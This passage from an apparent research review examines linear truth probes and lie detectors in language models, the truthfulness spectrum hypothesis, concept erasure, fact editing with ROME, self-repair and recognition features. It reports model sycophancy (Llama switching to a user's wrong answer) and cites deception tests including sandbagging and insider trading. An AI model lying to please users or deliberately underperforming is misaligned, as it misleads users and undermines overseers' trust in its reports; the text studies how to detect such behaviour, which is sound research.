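| Correct, endorsed | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Correct, rejected | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
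| Wrong, endorsed | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |

The direction (1, 0) is the true effect of correctness in this model, but it ranks the two middle rows in the wrong order because self-judgement has a larger effect that lies partly along the same direction. The direction (1, −2) is at right angles to the effect of self-judgement and separates correct from wrong answers perfectly. The same overlap could produce scores below chance in Lu's experiments, which did not test probes fitted to cancel the effect of self-judgement. Such a probe might do well within one task but would still fail on another if the two effects overlapped differently there.

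A shared direction for self-judgement could produce the pattern that led Orgad and colleagues to their conclusion. They asked each model whether its own answers were correct and used its replies as another way to detect errors. For the assistant version of Mistral-7B, these replies predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66 on TriviaQA, 0.48 on maths and 0.45 on Winobias, a test of how models interpret pronouns. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's judgement of its answers, in the same way on every task, would have had the same scores, so it would have seemed to work for factual recall and fail elsewhere. But probes trained on maths and on Winobias each reached 0.92 on their own task, so the activations must contain something that predicts errors on those tasks and that the model's replies don't reflect. Nobody has yet established whether this is another representation of truth or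 a collection of clues about where the model tends to go wrong.

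## Truth directions that range from general to specific

A model with a general truth direction could still produce all the transfer failures that Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues found, if it also has narrower directions. The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, proposed by Ying and colleagues, holds that some directions in a model's activations separate true from false in every domain, some in several domains, and some in only one. Training a probe on one domain does not favor the general direction, so the probe will usually find a mixture, and good transfer therefore does not rule out narrow directions.

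### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where a description of an action precedes the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong"

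Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four datasets, each with about 1,200 statements. It produced true claims, then made them false by negating them, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The ethical dataset has 4,000 examples adapted from an earlier collection.

Two more datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered multiple-choice science questions. A user then asked each question again, describing their scientific credentials and stating an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, Ying and colleagues counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest version, the user stated the model's original answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer 8.5 percent of the time.

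In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A false statement is then what the user asked for, so Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. They also used three existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive: insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Ying and colleagues' main results come from logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, applied to the average activation over the model's response. Probes tested on the domain they were trained on had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others, and the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. They transferred well to some of the deception tests too, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. In the other direction,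 the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a probe trained on all the domains together roughly matched the best single-domain probe on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that the single-domain probes had missed it.

Some of the transfer among the four generated datasets may come from how Gemini made them. It made some of the false claims by adding a negation to true ones, as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", so words like "not" are a clue to falsehood in all four. This can't explain all of the transfer, because probes also transferred to and from the ethical examples, which have a different source and format.

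### What the two lying datasets measure

The expectation-inverted dataset reverses the truth labels, so a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 0 on it, and a probe that detected whether a statement does what the user asked would have an AUROC of 1. The other datasets mostly can't distinguish the two properties, because in them the user asks for a fact and a true statement provides one.

Suppose a model represents truth in the first number of each activation and compliance with the request in the second:

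| Request | Statement | Label | Activation | Probe trained on facts: *h*₁ + *h*₂ | Probe trained on everything: *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | True | Honest | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Tell me a fact | False | Lie | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Pretend to be dishonest | True | Lie | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Pretend to be dishonest | False | Honest | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two rows sorts them perfectly but gives the last two the same score, so its AUROC on those is 0.5. A probe trained on all four rows sorts every row correctly. Ying and colleagues found this same pattern, but the model in the table has exactly one truth direction, and the jointly trained probe does not use it; the "general truth direction" it finds is a direction for doing what the user asked.

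*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows the same ambiguity in a game where a model should report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on trials with a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, always with the true number as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but its score still shows that the activations contained information about the true number.

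Ying and colleagues could run a similar test by labelling the expectation-inverted statements as true or false and repeating the joint training. This would show whether one direction can separate true statements from false ones under both kinds of request. Relabelling alone would not improve their original probes, whose AUROC would change from about 0.55 to about 0.45.

Another problem is that some answers labeled sycophantic may not be lies. A physicist's disagreement with an answer to a physics question is some evidence that the answer is wrong, so a model that switches to the physicist's answer might have been persuaded. In that case, a truth probe should not flag the new answer as a lie. Llama switched more often when its original answer was wrong or less confident, as one would expect if it was partly responding to evidence. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only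 confident answers or only answers that were originally correct. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation, but an expert could still have persuaded a model that was confident in its original answer.

The sycophancy probe's high accuracy within its own domain is also inconclusive. The user contradicted the model's earlier answer in every "lie" and agreed with it in every honest case. A probe could therefore achieve this accuracy by detecting the disagreement, without detecting whether the model still believes its first answer.

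### A similarity measure that takes the data into account

Ying and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. Because ordinary cosine similarity can make probes look less alike than their scores are, they used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations. This matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For two probes *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>:

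similarity = *w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>B</sub> / (√(*w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>A</sub>) × √(*w*<sub>B</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>B</sub>))

Suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes *w*<sub>A</sub> = (1, 1) and *w*<sub>B</sub> = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. In the weighted version, the numerator is 100 − 1 = 99 and the denominator is √101 × √101 = 101, so the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. It is high because the probes' weights differ only on the second number, which hardly affects their scores.

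Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence that tasks have separate truth directions.

The near-perfect fit is less informative about why transfer fails. The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One probe was trained on the test domain and separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so its scores can nearly stand in for the labels. A high correlation with those scores therefore means that the other probe also separates true from false statements well, which is what a high AUROC means.

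*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) derives the relationship between a transferred probe's AUROC and its weighted similarity to the test domain's own probe. Both depend on *s*, the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of its scores within each group. If there are equally many true and false statements and the scores in each group are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2). If the test domain's own probe separates the groups very well, the weighted similarity is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²).

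| *s* | AUROC | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities rise with *s* and level off similarly, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. In tests on three models, several layers and three subject areas, including gender classification, *R*² was always above 0.93, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine similarity. The relationship is weaker for difference-of-means probes, where *R*² fell to 0.79.

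The relationship holds for gender as well as for truth, so it is a general property of linear probes and does not favour the spectrum hypothesis over its rivals. It also can't be used to predict how well a detector will do on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing the similarity requires labelled examples of that kind, and anyone who has them could measure the transfer directly.

### Removing directions from the activations

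If general and specific directions coexist, it should be possible to remove one sort and find the other. Ying and colleagues did this with a procedure they call stratified iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction.
2. Remove the component along that direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. This produces several general directions at right angles to one another.
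4. Do the same for groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove what only those domains share.
5. Train probes on single domains, using the activations that remain.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The next few also worked well across the domains. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Ying and colleagues take this as constructive evidence that both general and domain-specific truth directions exist.

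Probes can find several general directions even if the model represents truth along only one. In Marks and Tegmark's example, truth lies along (1, 0), an irrelevant feature lies along (1, 1), and logistic regression finds (1, −1). If true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), removing the component along (1, −1) moves these averages to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a second probe can still partly separate true statements from false ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is not ideal for erasing a concept, but they chose it because it yields many accurate directions.

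Their second method erases more thoroughly. *LEACE* (2023), which is short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their dimensions are uncorrelated, which is called whitening.
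2. Remove the direction along which the rescaled averages of true and false statements differ.
3. Undo the rescaling.

The new activation is *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*), where *μ* is the average activation, *W* whitens, *P* picks out the component to remove, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. In the example above, this moves both averages to (0, 0). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two classes, the edit removes at most one direction. It also notes that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score, but in the experiments of Ying and colleagues, the AUROC on the erased domain fell to about 0.5.

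Ying and colleagues erased truth directions for one domain at a time, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the other domains remained almost perfect within their own domain, but they now transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others. The erased domain and the training domain both affected which transfers failed. They then fitted a model in which any group of domains can share directions. The best fit gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to directions that are fully general or specific to one domain.

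These results show that information about the labels is spread over directions of differing generality, but not that all of those directions represent truth. Suppose the first number in each activation represents truth in every domain, the second contains a clue to the label specific to the definitional dataset, and the third contains one specific to the fictional dataset. True definitional statements average (1, 1, 0), true fictional ones average (1, 0, 1), and false statements average the negatives of these. If the activations vary equally in all directions within each class, erasing the definitional truth direction subtracts half of (1, 1, 0) from the true fictional average and leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). A new fictional probe would still work well, but it would rely mostly on the fictional clue and so transfer less well. This model would have only one truth direction, and the other directions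 would reflect quirks of the datasets. Some such quirks could also be common to several domains. Ying and colleagues note that model-written statements may contain such spurious features. Word-based classifiers like Garg's would help measure how much of the domain-specific accuracy these features explain.

### Steering along general and specific directions

If the model uses a domain-specific direction when it answers, that direction is less likely to be a quirk of the dataset. Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses such directions, with 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added each direction at layer 15 and measured how much this changed the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

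The 14 domain-specific directions raised the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, among the tenth of questions where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, and almost zero where it favoured the wrong one. The specific directions therefore mostly strengthened answers that were already right, by making the wrong alternative less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong one more.

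Ying and colleagues consider the possibility that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses just the specific ones. But the steering test is a poor basis for comparing them. All the questions were factual, as were most of the datasets behind the specific directions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because it included sycophancy, as Ying and colleagues also suggest. A better comparison would use a general direction found from factual datasets alone, and would also test steering on something other than factual questions.

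Ying and colleagues' effects may all have been small because they used trained probes, which steered models much less well than differences of means in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. This doesn't explain why the general and specific directions had opposite effects. Marks and Tegmark's city directions also changed judgments about Spanish words, so a direction that works across domains can evidently affect a model's output, at least when both domains are factual.

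### How post-training affects sycophantic lying

Ying and colleagues also compared assistant models with their base versions. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the assistant versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. The direction for sycophancy was less similar to the directions for the other kinds of truth in the assistant versions than in the base versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change in similarity, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily.

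The direction for factual truth seems to change little in post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth directions from base and assistant versions had high cosine similarities, and that probes trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well on the assistant version. The two findings are compatible if post-training mainly changes how the model represents sycophantic answers. The models generated the sycophantic answers themselves, so the two versions may also have given sycophantic answers to different questions.

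Ying and colleagues suggest that the greater separation may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Training Mistral-7B to disagree with users who were wrong reduced its sycophancy from 28 to 2 percent, but barely changed how well a probe trained on sycophancy prompts transferred to ordinary true and false statements (AUROC 0.844 before training and 0.836 after).

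Pandey's transfer results are also much better than those of Ying and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. According to the paper's appendix, the probes that transferred were logistic regressions on full activations. This rules out Pandey's explanation for the better results, which is that probes trained on full activations pick up task-specific features, while a difference of means captures what the tasks share.

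A more likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey's probes read the activation before the model replied, and learned to detect that the user's answer to a trivia question was wrong, whether or not the model then agreed with it. Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the reply, and used only cases where the model had given in. A model might recognise a user's false claim in the same way as any other false statement, but still represent its own agreement differently. Pandey's results support the first part, but don't settle whether the model represents its agreement differently.

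### Whether joint training finds a direction or adds several up

The best evidence for a general direction is how well probes trained on one kind of truth worked on the others. A probe trained only on definitional statements, for example, can't have combined separate definitional and empirical directions. The evidence is weaker for a direction that also covers the two lying datasets, since it comes only from a probe trained on those datasets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this probe may only add up specific directions. The averaged direction did the same in the earlier example with one axis per domain.

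Researchers can test this by leaving a domain out of training. Azizian and colleagues' error detectors failed this test even after training on six tasks. Ying and colleagues explain such failures by saying that the probes miss the general direction. That explanation is less convincing here than for transfer between two datasets, because training on varied data should help cancel out the peculiarities of each dataset. Six tasks may have been too few, since Liu and colleagues got better transfer by training on more than 40 datasets, though their probe used many activations at once. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report that training on 28 families of falsehoods transferred to new kinds of lying, but their strongest probes were non-linear and so could work without a single direction.

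The difficulty of the statements matters as well as the number of domains. Poulis and colleagues observe that the five kinds of truth were similarly difficult, but their own probes failed within a single subject when the statements required more counting. A direction could therefore be general across subjects and still work only for easy statements.

The spectrum hypothesis fits all of these results, which is partly a weakness, because researchers can attribute any successful transfer to a general direction and any failure to a specific one. Eight domains form 255 groups that might share a direction, so almost any table of transfer scores will fit some combination of them. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted which domains share directions before anyone trained a probe on them. For lie detection, Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data available, but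 warn that the detector may still miss a new kind of deception.

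## Whether a fact is stored and recalled in one way

Truth probes measure the result of a longer process. Before a model can register that "Paris is in France" is true, it must have learned the fact in training and retrieve it while processing the sentence. Researchers study these earlier steps mostly by having models complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The results bear on three separate questions: where a model stores a fact in its weights, how it recalls the fact, and how it registers that it knows the fact. A model could, for example, store each fact in one place but recall it by several routes, or use one route but have several signals that it knows the answer.

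### Parts, copies and realisers

"Several mechanisms" can also mean different things, as corkscrews illustrate. The screw and lever of a waiter's corkscrew are parts of one mechanism, because neither can remove a cork alone. Two identical waiter's corkscrews are copies, and having both is redundancy. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are two realisers, because each does the whole job in a different way.

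Removing a component can show whether a network needs it for a task, because the network then fails at that task. Removal can't distinguish two copies of one mechanism from two different mechanisms that do the same task, because in both cases the remaining one still works. A network that keeps working after damage may therefore have only copies of one mechanism. To find out, researchers have to examine how the replacement works, and whether the network uses it in normal operation or only after the damage.

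*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the difference between two mechanisms for the same function and two parts of one mechanism. One network decides whether a number is divisible by 6 by memorising the multiples of 6. Another adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, subtracts 1.5, and answers yes if the total is positive. The two networks compute the same function by different mechanisms. The second network's two divisibility tests, however, are parts of one mechanism, since neither is enough alone.

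### Where a model stores a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced one method for locating facts and another for changing them. The locating method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original values at one token and a few adjacent layers, and measure how much of the probability returns. A large recovery means the restored values carry information about the answer.

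Meng and colleagues found the largest effects at the last token of the subject, in the MLPs of the early and middle layers. (An MLP is the small conventional network that follows attention in each layer.) Their editing method, ROME, treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, describes the steps:

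1. Run the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" and record the input to *W* at the last token of the name. This is the key *k*.
2. Search for a value *v* that would make the model continue with "England" instead of "France".
3. Change *W* so that *k* now produces *v*.

In its simplest form, the change is

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

Multiplying this by *k* gives *v*, as required. A subject whose key is at right angles to *k* keeps its old value, but the value of a subject with a similar key shifts partly towards *v*. ROME therefore also accounts for how the keys of many other subjects vary.

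Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had located the facts. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. They had compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues checked the match for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit. Edits at layer 6 nevertheless achieved 99 percent of the maximum possible success, and did slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

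These percentages are less striking because edits scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. At most, tracing explained about 3 percent more of the variation.

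Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a fact can be stored in different layers, but the experiment does not show that training stores facts that way. A successful edit at layer 20 shows only that researchers can put a fact there. Chughtai and colleagues mention a related suspicion that an edit may add a "loud" fact that drowns out the original.

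The tracing results are better evidence of variation, since they place some facts in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. However, causal tracing finds where information is present in the activations, and the weights that supplied it could be in earlier layers. Even if the model does store different facts at different layers, this would be multiple realisation only if the layers stored them by different means, which tracing does not test.

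### How a model recalls a fact

Chughtai and colleagues studied recall in Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can estimate how much it adds directly to each token's score. Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution:

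- **Subject heads** are attention heads that read mainly from the subject. They raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome.
- **Relation heads** read mainly from "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** read from both and make both kinds of contribution.
- **MLPs** at the last token also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

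Some subject heads respond even when their information is irrelevant. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This does little harm, because only the right answer gets support from both the subject and the relation. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
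| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these are the only possible answers, the subject's contribution alone gives Italy and Rome a probability of 47 percent each. Adding the second contribution raises Italy's probability to 79 percent.

The subject and relation contributions are parts of one mechanism. The subject contribution supplies facts about the Colosseum, the relation contribution supplies countries, and neither reliably identifies the answer alone. The paper calls them "independent" mechanisms, which is true of how they compute their contributions, but they aren't alternative ways to recall the fact.

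The relation heads and the MLPs are a better candidate for two realisers, since both raise the scores of countries in general, the heads through attention and the MLPs without it. But Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the MLPs may take their input from the relation heads, which would make them successive steps in one process. Researchers could test this by disabling the relation heads and checking whether the MLPs still raise countries' scores.

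Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts, but they found similar mechanisms in other models, including GPT-J. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, which would make the division less clear.

### What happens when researchers remove a component

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found that disabling a layer usually lowered the right answer's score by less than the layer had added to it, even though later layers may also depend on that layer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output from unrelated prompts. In one example, when they disabled the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more than before. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent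 of the lost score.

Only part of the 70 percent comes from other components taking over the removed layer's role, though some AI safety researchers cite this result as evidence that neural computations are multiply realisable. The rest arises because some later MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less once the layer that raised it is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a component that cancels 70 percent of an earlier one's contribution. The table compares such a case with one in which a backup component takes over.

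| Case | Layer A adds | Layer B adds | Total | B adds after A's removal | New total | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| B corrects A | 10 | −7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The score falls by 3 instead of 10 in both cases, so both count as 70 percent repair, but in the second case no other component performs A's function after A is removed. McGrath and colleagues found that the balance between the two effects depends on depth, with extra contributions from attention layers mattering more when they disabled earlier layers. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs that stopped lowering the score.

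Rushing and Nanda found a further effect that involves no replacement. They disabled single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final activation, so the network's last normalisation divides by less and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and its removal makes normalisation scale everything up by 2 percent. The change in the score is

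0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

A 2 percent change in scale therefore restores more than half of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation may account for 30 percent of the repair. They also found that repair varies widely between tokens and sometimes exceeds the original loss, so 70 percent is not a general rate.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks make corrections routinely, even without damage. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The two layers' contributions have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when the researchers doubled it, and sometimes added something similar to it when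 they removed it.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. After "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the interpretations might be hundreds, thousands and millions. They did not test this explanation, and they are cautious about linking their finding to self-repair. The pattern can't explain all self-repair, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did observe repair. But it gives researchers studying truth another reason to compare layers, since a probe might detect something that the next layer removes.

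The best evidence of a real backup comes from a task that doesn't involve factual recall. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. If researchers disable them, heads in later layers copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda report that these later heads also copy names in ordinary text when no heads are disabled, and that they start copying names when given the activation that the earlier heads normally receive. The later heads therefore seem to perform the same operation in response to the same signal, and to be inactive when an earlier head has already copied the name. That makes them copies of the earlier heads rather than different realisers, because a difference in position is not enough under Polger and Shapiro's conditions.

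### How a model registers that it knows

A model also needs some way to tell whether it has a fact to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in two Gemma 2 models, using films, cities, songs and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They applied sparse autoencoders to the activation at the end of each name and looked for features that were active almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones.

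Ferrando and colleagues found both "known" and "unknown" features, and the best ones worked for all four categories. The "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan". The most general features were in the middle layers, while those in earlier layers were more specialised and less accurate. Because they selected features for generality, their result shows that the models have a general signal but does not rule out narrower ones.

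Steering showed that the network uses these features. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names, and could even make it answer that it didn't know where LeBron James was born. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made it decline far fewer questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but it led the model to give a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

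The "known" and "unknown" features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract facts attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition therefore seems to be an early step in recall that helps determine whether later steps retrieve anything.

A feature in a sparse autoencoder can be zero or positive but never negative, so a single axis from unfamiliar to familiar would need two features, one for each end. Finding two features therefore does not mean that the model represents recognition in two ways.

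Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature, in the assistant version of the older Gemma 2B, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This feature tracks a different property from the recognition features, because a model can recognise a famous person without knowing the fact it is asked for.

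### Two pathways to a correctness signal

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that a model represents correctness in more than one way. Like Orgad and colleagues, they trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was wrong. They then investigated where the probes' information came from. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on questions from PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and NQ.

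They began by estimating how much the probe's result depended on attention to the key words of the question. On TriviaQA and NQ, the estimates formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that some answers get their correctness signal from the question while others don't, and Luo and colleagues tested the idea in three ways:

1. **Attention knockout.** For a question about the capital of South Carolina, they stopped all later tokens from attending to "capital" and "South Carolina", up to the layer that the probe reads. If the probe's prediction flipped between right and wrong, they called the case question-anchored. If it stayed the same, they called it answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities changed a lot in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Blocking random words of the question had little effect on either.
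2. **Token patching.** They took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the key words with those from another question, which should make the answer look wrong. The probe's prediction flipped much more often in question-anchored cases.
3. **Answer alone.** They removed the question and ran only the model's answer through the network. The probe's probabilities again changed substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed nearly the same in the others.

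Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern well-known people and things, while answer-anchored answers more often concerned obscure ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in its own answer when it doesn't.

Another probe predicted each case's group from the unaltered activations, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 in three models. Luo and colleagues used this probe to combine two error detectors, one trained on each group. This mixture of probes beat a single probe by about one to six points in six base models. On PopQA, for example, it raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921, while combining two ordinary probes gave 0.891. A second method, which adjusts how strongly the answer attends to the question, usually did better and reached 0.940.

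### Whether sorting by flips creates the two groups

Luo and colleagues defined the groups by whether the probe's prediction flipped, and this could divide cases into two groups even if all of them worked the same way. Suppose that blocking the question lowers the probe's score by 3 in every case:

| Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
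| 1.5 | 0.82 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.64 | Question-anchored |
| 6 | 0.998 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | Answer-anchored |

Both answers lose the same amount of information from the question. The second gets a different label only because the probe's confidence in it was higher to begin with.

The two peaks are better evidence because they appeared before any sorting, but confidence may have affected them too. Luo and colleagues' estimate multiplies each attention weight by the rate at which the probe's error changes with that weight. This rate is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. If both answers in the table are correctly classified, the gap is 0.18 for the first and 0.0025 for the second, so the estimate for the second would be over 70 times smaller even if both answers depended equally on the question.

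The link with knowledge could also be a by-product of how the answers were sorted. Suppose that a probe without the question tends to predict "wrong", which would be a sensible default where most answers are wrong. Blocking the question would then flip the probe's predictions for answers it had classified as right and leave its other predictions unchanged. The question-anchored group would consist mostly of answers initially classified as right, so it would be more accurate and concern more famous subjects. Comparing answers with the same initial probe score would show how much of the difference between the groups remains.

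The three tests are not fully independent either, since removing the question and blocking attention to it remove much the same information. Token patching differs more from the other two, but a confident prediction would resist that change too. The mixture of probes shows that the division helps detect errors. To show that it reflects two pathways, researchers would also need to try other divisions, such as by the subject's fame or the original probe's confidence. A division that helps within one dataset also may not help on another, as was the case with Azizian and colleagues' mixture of small networks.

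Even if there are two groups, the answer-anchored signal may not be a separate way of checking an answer. The model often answered in full sentences. One of Luo and colleagues' examples says that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House, so the answer still mentions South Carolina when the question is removed, and the model could still check the same fact. This is impossible with a one-word answer, because "Columbia" is right if the question is about South Carolina and wrong if it is about Ohio. Without the question, a probe can only detect something like whether the answer seems typical or confident. That is a different property from correctness, so by the standard used for truth and honesty, the two signals would not be two ways of realising one state.

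Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. When a model recognises a name, its attention heads attend to the name and retrieve facts about it, so blocking that attention should change the probe's prediction. When it doesn't recognise the name, the heads attend to it less and retrieve little, so blocking the attention should change little. Question-anchored and answer-anchored cases could then come from the same mechanism, differing only in whether the model recognises the name. Researchers could test this by strengthening the "unknown" feature for famous names. If the explanation is right, many question-anchored cases should become answer-anchored.

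## Whether honesty and lying have one representation

To lie about a fact, a model must do more than recall it. Williams and colleagues set out the usual philosophical definition, in which someone lies by stating a false claim they do not believe. Some philosophers add that the speaker must intend to deceive. Deception means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, which does not require a lie. A footballer can deceive an opponent with a feint, and a salesperson can deceive a customer by leaving something out.

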